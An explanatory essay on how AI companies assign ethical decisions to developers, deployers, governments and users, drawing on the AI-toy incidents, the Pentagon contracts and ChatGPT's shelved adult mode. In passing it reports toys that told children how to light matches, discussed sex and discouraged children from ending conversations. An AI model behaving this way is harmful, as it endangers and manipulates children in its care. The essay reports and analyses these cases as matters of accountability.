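# Who Should Answer the Ethical Questions in AI Deployment: How Companies Assign Them to Governments, Users and the Market

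## Value choices in AI products and who could make them

Anyone who releases an AI product decides, deliberately or not, what it will do for people and what it will refuse to do. The company that trained the underlying model, the company that sells the finished product, the buyer or the government could make these choices. AI companies often say that a particular ethical question about their product is for one of the others to answer. In March 2026, for example, a consumer group reported that toymakers were advertising children's toys as running on leading AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, replied that "minors deserve strong protections" and that it requires every company building on its models to follow strict policies. The reply appears in NBC News Clone's *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, a rewritten copy of an NBC News report.

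OpenAI agreed that a question about its own technology matters, but deferred to the toymaker to deal with it. According to Futurism's *Model Behavior*, the company had earlier said more bluntly that toymakers had the responsibility to "keep minors safe" from sexual, violent and self-harm content. The deferral is only partial, though. OpenAI itself wrote the rule against exploiting, endangering or sexualising anyone under 18, and it says that it runs classifiers (programs that flag forbidden uses) and acts against companies that break the rule. It leaves toymakers to answer the many questions that the rule doesn't settle, such as what a talking bear should say when a four-year-old asks about death.

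That question is normative because it asks what ought to be done or allowed, so facts alone do not settle it. Researchers can count how often a toy mentions knives, but counting cannot determine whether a toy should answer a child's question about death honestly or suggest asking a parent. Either response contains a value choice, meaning a decision in a product that favours one interest or good over another, whether or not anyone noticed making it. The US Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a consumer group, found in 2025 that two toys at times discouraged its testers from leaving when they said they had to go (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). That behaviour favours long conversations over a child's wish to stop, whether someone chose it or it came with the model and nobody checked.

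### From the model to the child

PIRG's best-known case is Kumma, a talking teddy bear. OpenAI trained GPT-4o, the language model behind the bear's voice, so it is the developer, the organisation that trains or makes an AI model or system. (OpenAI itself uses "developer" for the firms that build on its models.) FoloToy, a toymaker in Singapore, used the model in the bear, so it is the deployer, the organisation that puts an AI system to use in a product, service or decision. FoloToy is also OpenAI's customer, a business that buys an AI product, because it got the model through OpenAI's API, the interface that other companies' software uses to send requests to the model. Most AI toys contain no AI themselves but send the child's words over the internet to the AI company and speak the reply. A parent buys the bear, and the child, who operates it, is the user.

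In November 2025, PIRG reported that Kumma, FoloToy's AI teddy bear, had told PIRG's testers how to find and light matches and had talked in depth about sex. OpenAI then suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, according to NPR's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). FoloToy stopped selling the bear and began a safety review, according to *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025), an entry in an OECD-hosted incident monitor.

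The user of a toy is also the person most affected by it, but in many products these are different people. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) describes a firm that buys a voice-recognition model from another company and builds it into a tool for finding cancer on lung X-rays. A hospital buys the tool, a doctor dictates comments to it, and a patient who neither chose nor operated it receives the diagnosis.

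Nobody in such a chain sees all of it. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), developers know the limitations and failure modes of their models but not how people will use them. The firms that adapt a model are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they customise it for the settings where harm occurs. Users understand their own purposes best but may not know about weaknesses already found further up the chain, sometimes because a supplier kept them confidential. Some risks come only from the way two companies' components interact, so neither company could have found them alone. Brown adds that a small firm selling directly to the public may lack the power to fix a fault in a model it rents, and needs a way to send the problem back up the chain.

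Legal terms for these parties vary. The EU's AI Act calls the developer a "provider" and uses "deployer" for the party that Reed and colleagues call the user. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" only for firms between the developer and the user. The wider definition of "deployer" given above covers both a toymaker that builds a model into a bear and a hospital that uses a diagnostic tool.

### Four senses of "responsible"

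When a company says it is or is not responsible for what a product did, it could mean several things. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) distinguish four meanings in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, drawing on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

- **Causal responsibility** belongs to anyone who was a cause of the event, even a minor one. The test they suggest is whether the actor's contribution was a necessary element in a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the event.
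- **Role-responsibility** covers the tasks, moral duties and legal duties that come with a position.
- **Liability** is exposure to legal sanction. In a negligence case the claimant has to show that the company owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a harm within the scope of that duty.
- **Moral responsibility** has two layers. An event is attributable to an actor who caused it voluntarily and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. The actor is also accountable, and deserves blame, if it fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care for others.

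On this account, an AI system can cause outcomes and have tasks, but it cannot be liable or morally responsible because it cannot choose to act otherwise. Liability and moral responsibility both require causation, but causation alone is not enough for either.

A company can therefore accept responsibility in one sense and reject it in another without contradicting itself. OpenAI could say of Kumma that its model produced the words about matches, that its own job was to police its customers and it did so, and that deciding what a child hears was FoloToy's job. It would be accepting causal responsibility and the job of policing customers, while rejecting the job of deciding what children hear and most of the blame. A listener thinking of only one sense of "responsibility" could take this as a full admission or a flat refusal.

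Different senses of responsibility can also apply to different parties. After an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors did not charge the company, and only the safety driver carried criminal liability. Porter and colleagues write that the driver was negligent but that there were also well-documented engineering failures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people frequently conflate responsibility with liability. Someone who does so will conclude that Uber was not morally responsible because it was not charged.

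### The problem of many hands

The chain behind Kumma is short, yet it is already hard to say who was at fault for the matches. In political theory, this difficulty is known as the problem of many hands, which Thompson (1980) described in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He was writing about government, where so many officials contribute in so many ways to a policy that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible for it. The usual responses were to blame whoever sits at the top or to blame the body as a whole, and he thought both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each person helped cause the outcome and acted voluntarily, and then to examine their excuses.

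Those excuses transfer easily to AI. One is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", which a model supplier could say about selling to a toymaker that would otherwise go to a rival. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, replies that if the excuse works for one party it works for all the others, and then no one is responsible. He also rejects ignorance as an excuse when an executive should have known that mistakes of a certain kind were probable, even if she did not foresee the particular one. By that standard, a company that rents out a general-purpose chatbot to toymakers can hardly plead ignorance when a toy says something unsuitable to a child.

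Thompson concedes that after everyone has received their proper share of blame, the harm may still be far larger than all the individual faults added together. Some philosophers go further and argue that AI can cause harm for which no person meets the conditions of responsibility, which is known as a responsibility gap. Thompson proposes appointing particular people, independent and well informed, to monitor an organisation's structure and get it changed, so that it is clear in advance who has failed if nothing changes.

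Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in a 1996 essay, where she also described three other barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, updates all four for machine learning.

In her version, the problem of many hands arises at several levels at once. No single person in a software company makes all the decisions, separate teams write separate parts, the program depends on other programs, and the hardware may be at fault. Machine learning adds another layer, because many people also contribute to the ready-made model inside a product. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing harm through all these layers as a technical problem that people can solve.

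Her next barrier is the "bug". Software makers describe errors as natural hazards that no one could have prevented. Machine learning makes this more plausible because every model errs at some rate. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94 per cent. Its developers can call each wrong diagnosis expected. If accuracy in the clinic falls well below 94 per cent, they can blame a bug, though the real cause may be their own negligence.

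People also blame the computer itself, which Nissenbaum compares to blaming the bullet in a shooting, because the bullet played a causal part but had no intent. The remaining barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies own the product but deny responsibility for what it does through terms of service that the buyer clicks to accept.

This makes it easy to defer, because each party in the chain can truthfully say that another contributed. NBC News Clone reports that Rachel Franz of the child advocacy group Fairplay described AI companies and toymakers as having a "who's on first?" debate.

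### What deferral resembles

A fair division of labour can look from outside like a company deferring ethical questions to others. A company whose model runs inside thousands of products cannot write rules for each one, and a toymaker using the model knows that its users are small children, so it is sensible for the toymaker to answer some of these questions. Porter and colleagues offer criteria for judging such an assignment. The role should be clear and suited to the context, its holder must have the abilities and support to carry it out, and it should not conflict with the holder's other duties.

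OpenAI's rule is clear, at least at its outer limit. It is much less certain that toymakers can carry out the rest, and OpenAI seems to have made little effort to find out. When PIRG signed up for developer access at OpenAI, Google and xAI, it met "no substantive vetting" about whether it meant to serve children, though Anthropic did ask. PIRG then managed to build an imitation AI teddy bear on the platforms of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. This tested only the companies' checks at sign-up, and later monitoring might catch what those checks miss. In Kumma's case, however, OpenAI suspended the toymaker after PIRG had published its findings.

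A developer can answer an ethical question itself instead of leaving it to governments, users or the market. Google's terms, for example, forbid organisations to use its AI in any service aimed at, or likely to reach, people under 18. However, PIRG found five toys whose makers claimed to use Google's models.

A company can admit ignorance without handing the decision to anyone else. For example, it might say that it does not know how years of conversation with a chatbot affect a small child. It begins to defer when it adds that parents must therefore judge for themselves.

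A company can also deny that any ethical question exists. A toymaker that calls its toy's advice on matches a bug and promises a patch is treating the advice as an engineering fault with an obvious right answer. Sometimes that is correct, and presumably no one at FoloToy wanted the bear to talk about sex. But whether a toy should tell a child where babies come from is a question of values, and a company that treats this as a bug too is making a value choice without admitting it.

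### Testing a deferral

Whether a company can reasonably defer an ethical question to another party depends on whether that party has the knowledge, power and mandate to decide it, and whether it actually does.

Knowledge means understanding what the product does, whom it affects, and that there is a choice to make. Power means being able to change the result by altering the product, refusing it or regulating it. The same party must have both. Thompson holds people responsible for a flawed structure when they had "the knowledge and power" to change it and did not. Reed and colleagues cite legal scholars who require both at the same time.

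A mandate is the standing to settle a question on behalf of the people the answer affects. It can come from an election, a statute, a contract, parental authority or the consent of those people. It is a separate requirement from knowledge and control because a company may fully understand and control its model and still have no standing to decide how other people's children should learn about death.

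The last part of the test is there because a party can have all three and still do nothing. The product then keeps running on its default, the behaviour it has until someone changes it, so whoever set the default has made the choice.

The maker of an AI toy knows who the users are and can add filters or withdraw the toy, but it usually cannot retrain the model. *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (Daily Voice, 2026) says that two of the seven toys PIRG tested for its 2026 report gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous objects. Their filters grew less reliable as the conversations went on. Seven is a small sample, but if the other five avoided such answers, toymakers have more power over the outcome than the two failures suggest. They have little mandate to make these choices, though, and some people deny that they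 have any. *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (Common Dreams, 2026) quotes advocates of state bans on the toys, who say that the public "cannot rely on corporations" to make these safety decisions.

Parents have the strongest mandate of anyone in the chain and can take the toy away, but they would have to listen to the conversations to know what it says. A state legislature has a mandate and the power to stop sales. *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026), from the trade blog toynews-online.biz, reports that California has used that power to pause sales of AI chatbot toys for children under 16. The pause takes effect on 1 January 2027, more than thirteen months after PIRG's report on Kumma.

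## The view that governments should decide

Many people in the technology industry say elected governments should decide what AI may be used for. Microsoft argued this for facial recognition in 2018, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did the same for military AI in 2026. The main argument is that elected governments have the democratic standing to make these decisions. Companies often add a separate argument about competition.

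### The democratic argument

The argument runs in four steps.

1. The value choices in a widely used AI product bind people who never agreed to them.
2. If a decision binds people who never agreed to it, they should have some way to choose and remove whoever makes it.
3. The public can vote out a legislator or a president, but it neither elects nor can dismiss a company's executives.
4. Elected bodies should therefore set the limits, and companies should work within them.

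Facial recognition shows why the first step is plausible. A shopping centre that buys a facial recognition system has agreed to the seller's terms, but its shoppers have not, and they may not know that the cameras can recognise them. Microsoft's *Facial recognition technology* (2018) describes hypothetical cases in which shops share records of what each person browsed and bought, and a government keeps a database of everyone who attended a political rally. People at the rally could not protect themselves by choosing another supplier.

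The moral argument depends on the second step. This step does not assume that politicians are wiser than engineers, because having a mandate to decide is different from knowing what to decide. A surgeon may know far better than the patient what should be done and still need the patient's consent.

A board can dismiss executives, and customers can leave, which might be an objection to the third step, but neither group is the public. Microsoft thought it made more sense for an elected government to set rules for companies than for unelected companies to set rules for a government.

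The argument's conclusion is fairly modest, because it concerns only the limits that the law should set. No legislature is going to write an AI teddy bear's answers about death, so companies would still make many value choices within the law even if the argument succeeds.

### The competition argument

Microsoft also argued that restraint by one or several companies achieves little if others keep selling, since governments can buy from them instead. *Facial recognition*, its follow-up from December 2018, warned of a "race to the bottom" in which companies must choose between social responsibility and market success. A law would set a minimum standard for all of them at once.

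This reasoning does not depend on democracy, because even if every executive and voter agreed on the right limits, a company that was alone in keeping to them could lose business to a competitor that ignored them. But a national law binds only the companies within its reach, and Microsoft itself mentioned competition between companies from different countries.

Where there is no law, the same reasoning can lead a company to sell. According to Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript*, Altman told employees that a rival, which he suggested could be Elon Musk's xAI, might tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want". He said OpenAI therefore had to stay involved. This resembles the excuse that someone else would have done it anyway, but it is stronger because Altman also claims that OpenAI's involvement leads to more safeguards than the rival would provide. That is a factual claim, and critics feared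 that companies reasoning this way would compete to loosen their limits.

### Altman and Luckey on elected leaders

Both arguments came up again in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI announced its own agreement hours later. Altman answered questions about the deal on X that weekend. Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic* quotes him as saying that "unelected leaders of private companies" should not have as much power as an elected government. He said OpenAI would switch off its service if the government broke the rules, but not because it disagreed with a lawful military decision, since "we trust their authority."

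Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* that Altman was surprised so many critics seemed to trust technology executives more than officials who answer, at least in theory, to Congress and the voters. A few days later, Altman told employees that OpenAI does not "get to make operational decisions" about the Pentagon's use of its technology, according to a source cited in Good Morning America's *OpenAI can't 'make operational decisions' on military's use of tech, CEO says* (2026).

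Altman's deference to government has limits. He pledged that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, because "it violates the Constitution", according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026). Someone who accepts the democratic argument could accept this exception, since the Constitution is itself law. But Altman would then be deciding what the Constitution forbids, possibly before any court had ruled and against the view of Congress. OpenAI also said that it controls how it trains its models and which requests they refuse. In practice, its position seems to be that the company decides what the tool will do and the government decides how to use it within those limits.

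Palmer Luckey, who founded the defence company Anduril, holds a stricter version of this view. In an interview reported in *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (Angelo, 2026), he said that anyone who wants a defence company to go "beyond the law" in choosing whom to work with wants a "corporatocracy". His example was Google, which in 2018 pulled out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, after thousands of employees protested. Luckey thinks such withdrawals give executives more say over foreign policy than the president has, and he holds this view regardless of who is president.

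Luckey gave a more detailed argument in a post on X, which the technology analyst Ben Thompson (not the Thompson who described the problem of many hands) quotes in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. Luckey asks whether "our elected leaders, or corporate executives" should regulate the military, and argues that seemingly simple limits are complicated. If a contract allows autonomous systems only for defence, for example, someone has to decide what counts as autonomous and what counts as defensive. He asks whether it is defensive to protect an asset during an attack, or to station a carrier group off the coast of a country that regards the United States as the aggressor.

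This is Luckey's best point. A supplier that writes such a limit may have to decide hard cases during a military operation. A statute would be equally vague and would also need interpreting, but Luckey argues that voters should be able to remove the people who interpret it. The principle isn't wrong just because it suits his business, which sells to the military.

### Ben Thompson's argument from state power

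Ben Thompson agrees with Luckey's argument and asks what standard there could be for permitted uses, if not laws passed by an elected Congress. But his main argument, which he calls "much more basic and brutal", does not depend on believing in democracy.

Ben Thompson starts with international law, which he calls "fake" because no one has the power to enforce it against strong states. He argues that what a state can do depends on force, and that some weapons change the balance. The United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea, which already has nuclear weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and Thompson takes the comparison literally. If AI becomes that powerful, a company that controls it and dictates terms to the military is building a power base that could rival the state. Thompson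 thinks the United States would not tolerate this. In his view, either Anthropic accepts a subordinate position and leaves decisions about use to Congress and the president, or the government destroys the company or removes Amodei.

He adds that he does not want Anthropic destroyed, and that models at the time were "obviously not yet so powerful" as to rival the military.

Unlike the democratic argument, this one is about who will decide rather than who ought to. A dictatorship has as much reason as a democracy to crush an independent power, so the argument would apply equally well to an unelected government. It gives a company a prudential reason to submit but doesn't give the government a mandate. It may also be too narrow as a prediction, because a government can instead drop a difficult supplier and buy from another. Ben Thompson himself says one could argue that the dispute was "ending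 as it should" when the Pentagon replaced Anthropic. His prediction becomes more likely if one company has a capability that no rival can match.

### Earlier calls for regulation

Microsoft called for regulation in July 2018, while it was under pressure over a contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. It said the contract covered email, calendars and document management and involved no facial recognition, but the controversy had raised a real question. It asked Congress to set up a bipartisan expert commission. By December it no longer thought study was enough and wanted governments to start passing laws in 2019. These laws would let independent testers check facial recognition services for accuracy and bias, and would require people to review the results before a consequential decision. Police would need a court order to track a particular person continuously in public, except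 in an emergency.

Microsoft accepted that companies would still have ethical duties even if governments took the lead. Without waiting for governments to act, it turned down some customers where it saw greater human rights risks and adopted six principles for its own work. Some critics thought this was too little. The ACLU of Washington (2018), a civil liberties group, replied that the best way to prevent a surveillance state is not to build one. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argued in *How Microsoft Is Sparking a Crucial Conversation on Facial Recognition Technology* that Microsoft could have said more about what companies should do, individually and together.

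The next year, Facebook's chief executive wrote in *Four Ideas to Regulate the Internet* (Zuckerberg, 2019) that his company decided every day which speech was harmful and which advertisements were political. If we were starting from scratch, he wrote, "we wouldn't ask companies to make these judgments alone". He agreed with lawmakers who told him that Facebook had too much power over speech. He suggested that outside bodies set standards for harmful content and measure companies against them, and that regulation define a baseline for what is prohibited.

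In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that government intervention would be "critical" and suggested that the government consider licensing and testing requirements for models above a certain level of capability (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). He also said that companies have their own responsibility "no matter what Congress does". In his written evidence, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he added that everyone affected by the technology "should have a significant say" in how it develops. That is a much larger group than American voters. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) likewise says that governments, workers, independent experts and the public, among others, should shape AI's future, "not any one company or organization".

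### Following the law and asking for new law

"Governments should decide" can mean that a company will allow whatever the law now allows, or that a legislature should make a new rule. People often confuse the two, perhaps because both sound like respect for democracy, but a company can hold either view without the other.

In 2018, Microsoft asked for new laws while refusing some sales that were presumably legal. Amodei took a similar position in 2026, refusing certain uses while complaining that the law had "not yet caught up" with AI. A company could just as consistently accept every lawful use and oppose new rules. Altman has moved at least somewhat toward that position since 2023. SiliconANGLE reports that he disagreed with Amodei's support for more regulation because he thought the industry would be giving up liberty for safety.

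The difference matters most where no law covers a practice. In the statement that Ben Thompson quotes, Amodei points out that the US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A single record may reveal little, but a powerful model could combine many into a picture of a person's whole life, and do so for millions of people. Amodei says this is legal only because the law is out of date. Kahn calls the Pentagon's use of purchased data like this a legal grey area.

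If a company says it will permit whatever the law permits, it has no decision by an elected body to follow in this case. An agency decides whether to analyse the records, and the company decides whether to make that possible by supplying the model. Saying "we follow the law" doesn't remove the value choice and may hide who made it.

"Lawful" covers both what a legislature has considered and chosen to allow and what it has never considered. The democratic argument supplies a mandate only in the first case.

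One reply is that whatever the law does not forbid is permitted, so the absence of a law is itself a rule. This is often legally correct, but the company is usually as free to refuse a sale as to make it, so the principle doesn't settle which it should do. The principle also exists mainly to protect private people from the state, so it gives much weaker support to a state agency that wants new ways to watch them.

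Deferring to existing law is also difficult when the government is the customer, because it may write some of the rules itself. According to Kahn, Charles Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI pointed out that the Pentagon can change its own policies on autonomous weapons whenever it wants. A department's policy has a weaker democratic mandate than a statute. OpenAI responded by writing existing laws into its contract to protect against later changes. This precaution is sensible but in some tension with the democratic argument, since an elected Congress might make those changes.

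A company can ask for new law and still take a side. Microsoft proposed that people who enter a shop with a clear notice about facial recognition should count as having consented to it. It acknowledged that consumer groups would want more and that European law already required more. Its proposal favoured shops that want to use the technology over shoppers who would rather not be identified, though Congress could have rejected it. A company also gives up little by calling for regulation in general terms. When OpenAI put forward policy ideas in April 2026, critics called them a cover for "regulatory nihilism", according to *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026).

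### If the law is too slow

Lawmakers admit they are slow. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Dick Durbin said that the Senate was created to "slow things down". His committee had just approved four bills on the abuse of children on social media, an issue he said had waited almost two decades. Senator Richard Blumenthal said that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media". People can suffer a great deal of harm while a legislature deliberates, and some of it is hard to reverse. Microsoft warned that the problems with facial recognition would be much harder to contain after five years without regulation.

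A defender of the democratic argument can accept all this and still let a company set its own limits until there is a law, provided that the company states them publicly, pushes for legislation and defers to it once it passes. Microsoft did roughly this in 2018, and Blumenthal invited companies to do so when he told the hearing that the industry "doesn't have to wait for Congress". This seems the most reasonable arrangement available, but a company's interim limits can stay in place for decades if Congress never acts.

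### If the law allows something wrong

A use of AI can be legal and still wrong. Even Ben Thompson, who rejects Anthropic's claim to a veto, recalls how creatively the National Security Agency interpreted surveillance law before Edward Snowden exposed its programmes. He says one might have hoped telecom companies would take a stand like Anthropic's.

However, the democratic argument does not depend on the law being right. People disagree about what is right, so they need a procedure for settling what the government may do. This reply does not establish that every company must help. A printer who refuses to print recruitment posters does not stop the army from recruiting as long as there are other printers, but a refusal by the only printer would amount to a veto.

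The effect of a company's refusal therefore depends largely on how many suppliers there are. Until early 2026 only Anthropic's models had been cleared for the Pentagon's classified work, so its refusal mattered a great deal. Once OpenAI and xAI had reached agreements, the same refusal threatened elected control much less, but it also protected far fewer people from surveillance. Luckey could rightly answer that the public would face a veto again if most of Silicon Valley refused together.

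### If the government is wrong

Governments make mistakes and have interests of their own. In a reply to Zuckerberg, the Internet Governance Project mocked the idea of regulation as a "neutral, omniscient, practically divine external force". The magazine Reason argued that large technology companies welcome regulation because it helps protect them from competitors, as it once helped the rail barons.

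Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, gives a later example. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission designated three firms whose bond ratings would count under its capital rules, but it never published criteria for others to qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three firms, and they went on to give top ratings to the subprime mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. Gomez has an interest in the argument, since he competes with the larger AI companies that he accuses of wanting similar privileges, but the example shows how a public rule can entrench the judgement of a few private firms.

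The usual argument for letting governments decide is that voters can replace a government and courts can overrule it, while the public has no comparable way to correct a company. Microsoft added that law can outlast a single administration. The argument is strongest when one body sets the limit and another uses the technology, as in Microsoft's proposal that police should need a court order. It is much weaker when a company relies on trusting the department that buys its product. Altman's trust rested on his belief that the US government "does its best to follow law and policy", a claim about how officials behave that could turn out to be false.

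Legislators may also lack the knowledge to write good rules. Microsoft suggested they get expert advice, noting that Congress had created 28 commissions over the previous decade. AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, could supply some of the technical knowledge. Altman said in September 2026 that working closely with them would become more important as AI grew more capable, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

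### Which government?

A government's mandate comes from its own voters, but AI companies sell worldwide. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says ‘Government Should Be More Powerful Than Corporations.’ Which Government?* notes that OpenAI operates in every country except Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. Canadian officials met OpenAI executives after learning that the company's systems had flagged a person who later committed a mass shooting, and that the company had not told the authorities beforehand. OpenAI promised new protocols for identifying dangerous cases, which another government might find too intrusive or too lax.

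Each country can make rules for its own territory, as Germany does by banning swastikas, and this works reasonably well for deciding what a chatbot may show people there. It works badly for people whom a foreign government uses AI to watch or attack, because they have no vote in the country that sets the limits. They don't elect Amodei either, and Anthropic's own limit did not cover all of them. The company objected to mass surveillance of Americans but supported lawful foreign intelligence work.

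## The view that users and customers should decide

No government has a mandate from everyone who uses ChatGPT, but perhaps each user could decide what it should do for them. On this view, adults choose how an AI product treats them, and businesses that build on a model choose how their own products behave. Three arguments support this view, based on autonomy, pluralism and local knowledge. Companies often treat them as one argument, although they justify giving different decisions to different people.

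### Autonomy

The autonomy argument is that adults are entitled to run their own lives, even if they do it badly. John Stuart Mill gave the classic version in *On Liberty* (1859), where he wrote that over "his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign". He made exceptions for children and for conduct that harms other people.

Altman (2025), in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, takes much the same position on ChatGPT. He wants to extend users' freedom "as far as possible without causing harm or undermining anyone else's freedom", but for teenagers he puts safety ahead of freedom. The chatbot does not flirt much by default, but it should if an adult asks. It should not give instructions for suicide by default, but it should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide.

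Like the democratic argument, this one holds even if someone else would decide better. A psychologist may be right that a lonely man would be happier without a flirtatious chatbot, but how he spends his evening is up to him. However, the argument covers only choices that mainly affect the chooser, and it assumes the chooser understands them. If a company trains its chatbot to flatter the man into staying another hour, it interferes with his choice, and a believer in autonomy should object.

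### Pluralism

People disagree about sex, religion, death and politics, and no answer a company in San Francisco picks will suit everyone. A pluralist concludes that the company should let people have different answers. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) leans toward this view, calling for AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape".

The argument from autonomy would protect an adult's choice even if everyone else thought it was a mistake. The argument from pluralism is based on the fact that people disagree about ethical questions, and it can justify letting a group choose. For example, a Catholic school and a secular one might set up the same AI tutor to discuss contraception differently, whatever the individual pupils want.

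Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, measured how far people's priorities differ. They ran a discrete choice experiment, which infers what people value from the options they pick, with 829 participants in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. It covered medical, financial and educational uses of AI. Overall, people cared most about privacy, fairness and transparency, and relatively little about sustainability and solidarity, but their priorities varied considerably by country and use.

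This partly supports pluralism, though differences between countries could equally be a reason for different national laws. The largest group, 47 per cent of participants, showed no particular preference for any of the eleven ethical principles except responsibility. Carroll and colleagues call this group "ethically disengaged" and say it defers to regulatory oversight, so nearly half of the people a pluralist would give these choices to may not want them.

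### Local knowledge

A charity for drug users may want its chatbot to say which drugs are dangerous to mix, while a homework helper for twelve-year-olds probably should not discuss this. The same model receives the same question in both cases, and the developer cannot tell which answer is appropriate unless the customer explains the setting.

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that central planners cannot gather what people on the spot know about "the particular circumstances of time and place". A developer writing one set of rules for thousands of products is in a similar position.

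This argument depends on the customer knowing more than the developer, and would fail if the developer knew as much. It also often favours the business customer over the user, since a hospital knows far more than a patient about how its wards work. Only some of the relevant knowledge is local. A hospital cannot easily find out how often a model invents a drug interaction, because that takes large-scale testing, which the developer is usually better placed to do.

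### The claim that AI is a neutral tool

People sometimes add that AI is only a tool with no values of its own, so users are responsible for any good or harm it does. Altman told a US Senate hearing in 2025 that OpenAI wants to trust adults "to be responsible with the tool", according to *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025). This doesn't mean he thinks the tool is neutral, and his own example of flirtation suggests it is not. Someone at OpenAI decided that ChatGPT should not flirt unless an adult asks it to, and letting it flirt with everyone would also have been a decision.

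The neutrality claim is much weaker than the other three arguments, and none of them depends on it. Librarians don't choose books neutrally, but adults may still read what they like and order what is missing. Pluralism assumes that products carry values, because otherwise nobody would need to adjust them. A hospital would know its patients better than the developer does even if the developer had built all its opinions into the model.

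The claim that AI is neutral gives developers an excuse, because if it were true, they would owe their users little beyond a product that works. The other arguments still leave developers with duties, such as telling adults what they are choosing, building settings that people can change and warning customers about the model's faults.

### "Not the elected moral police of the world"

OpenAI's plan for erotica in ChatGPT is the best-known attempt to apply the autonomy argument. In August 2025 the video journalist Cleo Abram asked Altman to name a decision that was best for the world but not for winning. After five seconds he answered that "we haven't put a sex bot avatar in ChatGPT yet", according to 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality*. He had just said that OpenAI could "juice growth" in ways that would make it less aligned with its users.

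Two months later, on 14 October, Altman announced "erotica for verified adults", to begin in December. 404 Media's *ChatGPT's Hail Mary* quotes his explanation that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health, and that this made it less enjoyable for many users without mental health problems.

The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an anti-pornography group, objected that not even adults should have erotic role-play with chatbots. That rejects the autonomy argument outright. The investor Mark Cuban had a more practical complaint, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*, reports. Cuban doubted that OpenAI could keep children out, and added that "we just don't know yet how addictive LLMs can be". (LLMs are large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT.)

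Altman replied on X that erotica was "just one example of us allowing more user freedom for adults". He wrote that "we are not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to how society treats R-rated films. Futurism's *Sam Altman Pushes Back on OpenAI's Foray Into Smut* quotes his reply most fully.

He kept several limits. Only adults would get the new content, OpenAI would still forbid things that harm others, and it would treat users in a mental health crisis very differently from other users. The company told Fortune (2025) that it was building a system to predict users' ages. If it could not confidently confirm a user's age, that user would get the version for under-18s until they proved they were an adult.

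Altman's sentence is plausible if "elected" means that OpenAI has no mandate to forbid adults something merely because it is in bad taste. But OpenAI still had to make moral judgements about what counts as harm and who counts as being in crisis. Industry makes such judgements in the film comparison too, since the film industry's own association runs the ratings in the United States. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, thought that people were conflating erotica with romantic relationships between users and chatbots. 404 Media quotes her as saying that the relationships worried her more because they could leave users "pretty vulnerable to the AI company". A company that offers one and forbids the other is also making a value choice.

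Adult mode did not launch in December. In March 2026, Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* described a version that would produce only text. The autonomy argument does not obviously justify that restriction, since an adult's right to choose seems to cover pictures as well as words.

The eight members of OpenAI's council on wellbeing and AI had unanimously warned that users could become emotionally dependent and that minors would find ways to get access. One member feared a "sexy suicide coach". According to The Decoder, OpenAI had already told the council that it would go ahead anyway. Engadget reports that the age-prediction system at one point misclassified minors as adults about 12 per cent of the time. Around 100 million teenagers use ChatGPT each week, so that error rate could have given some 12 million of them access. OpenAI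 replied that its system met industry standards and that none is foolproof.

Later that month OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) lists several causes. When engineers trained models on sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. Some employees doubted that the project fitted OpenAI's mission, and some investors saw a "relatively small upside" for the risk to the company's reputation. OpenAI said it would first do long-term research on the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment.

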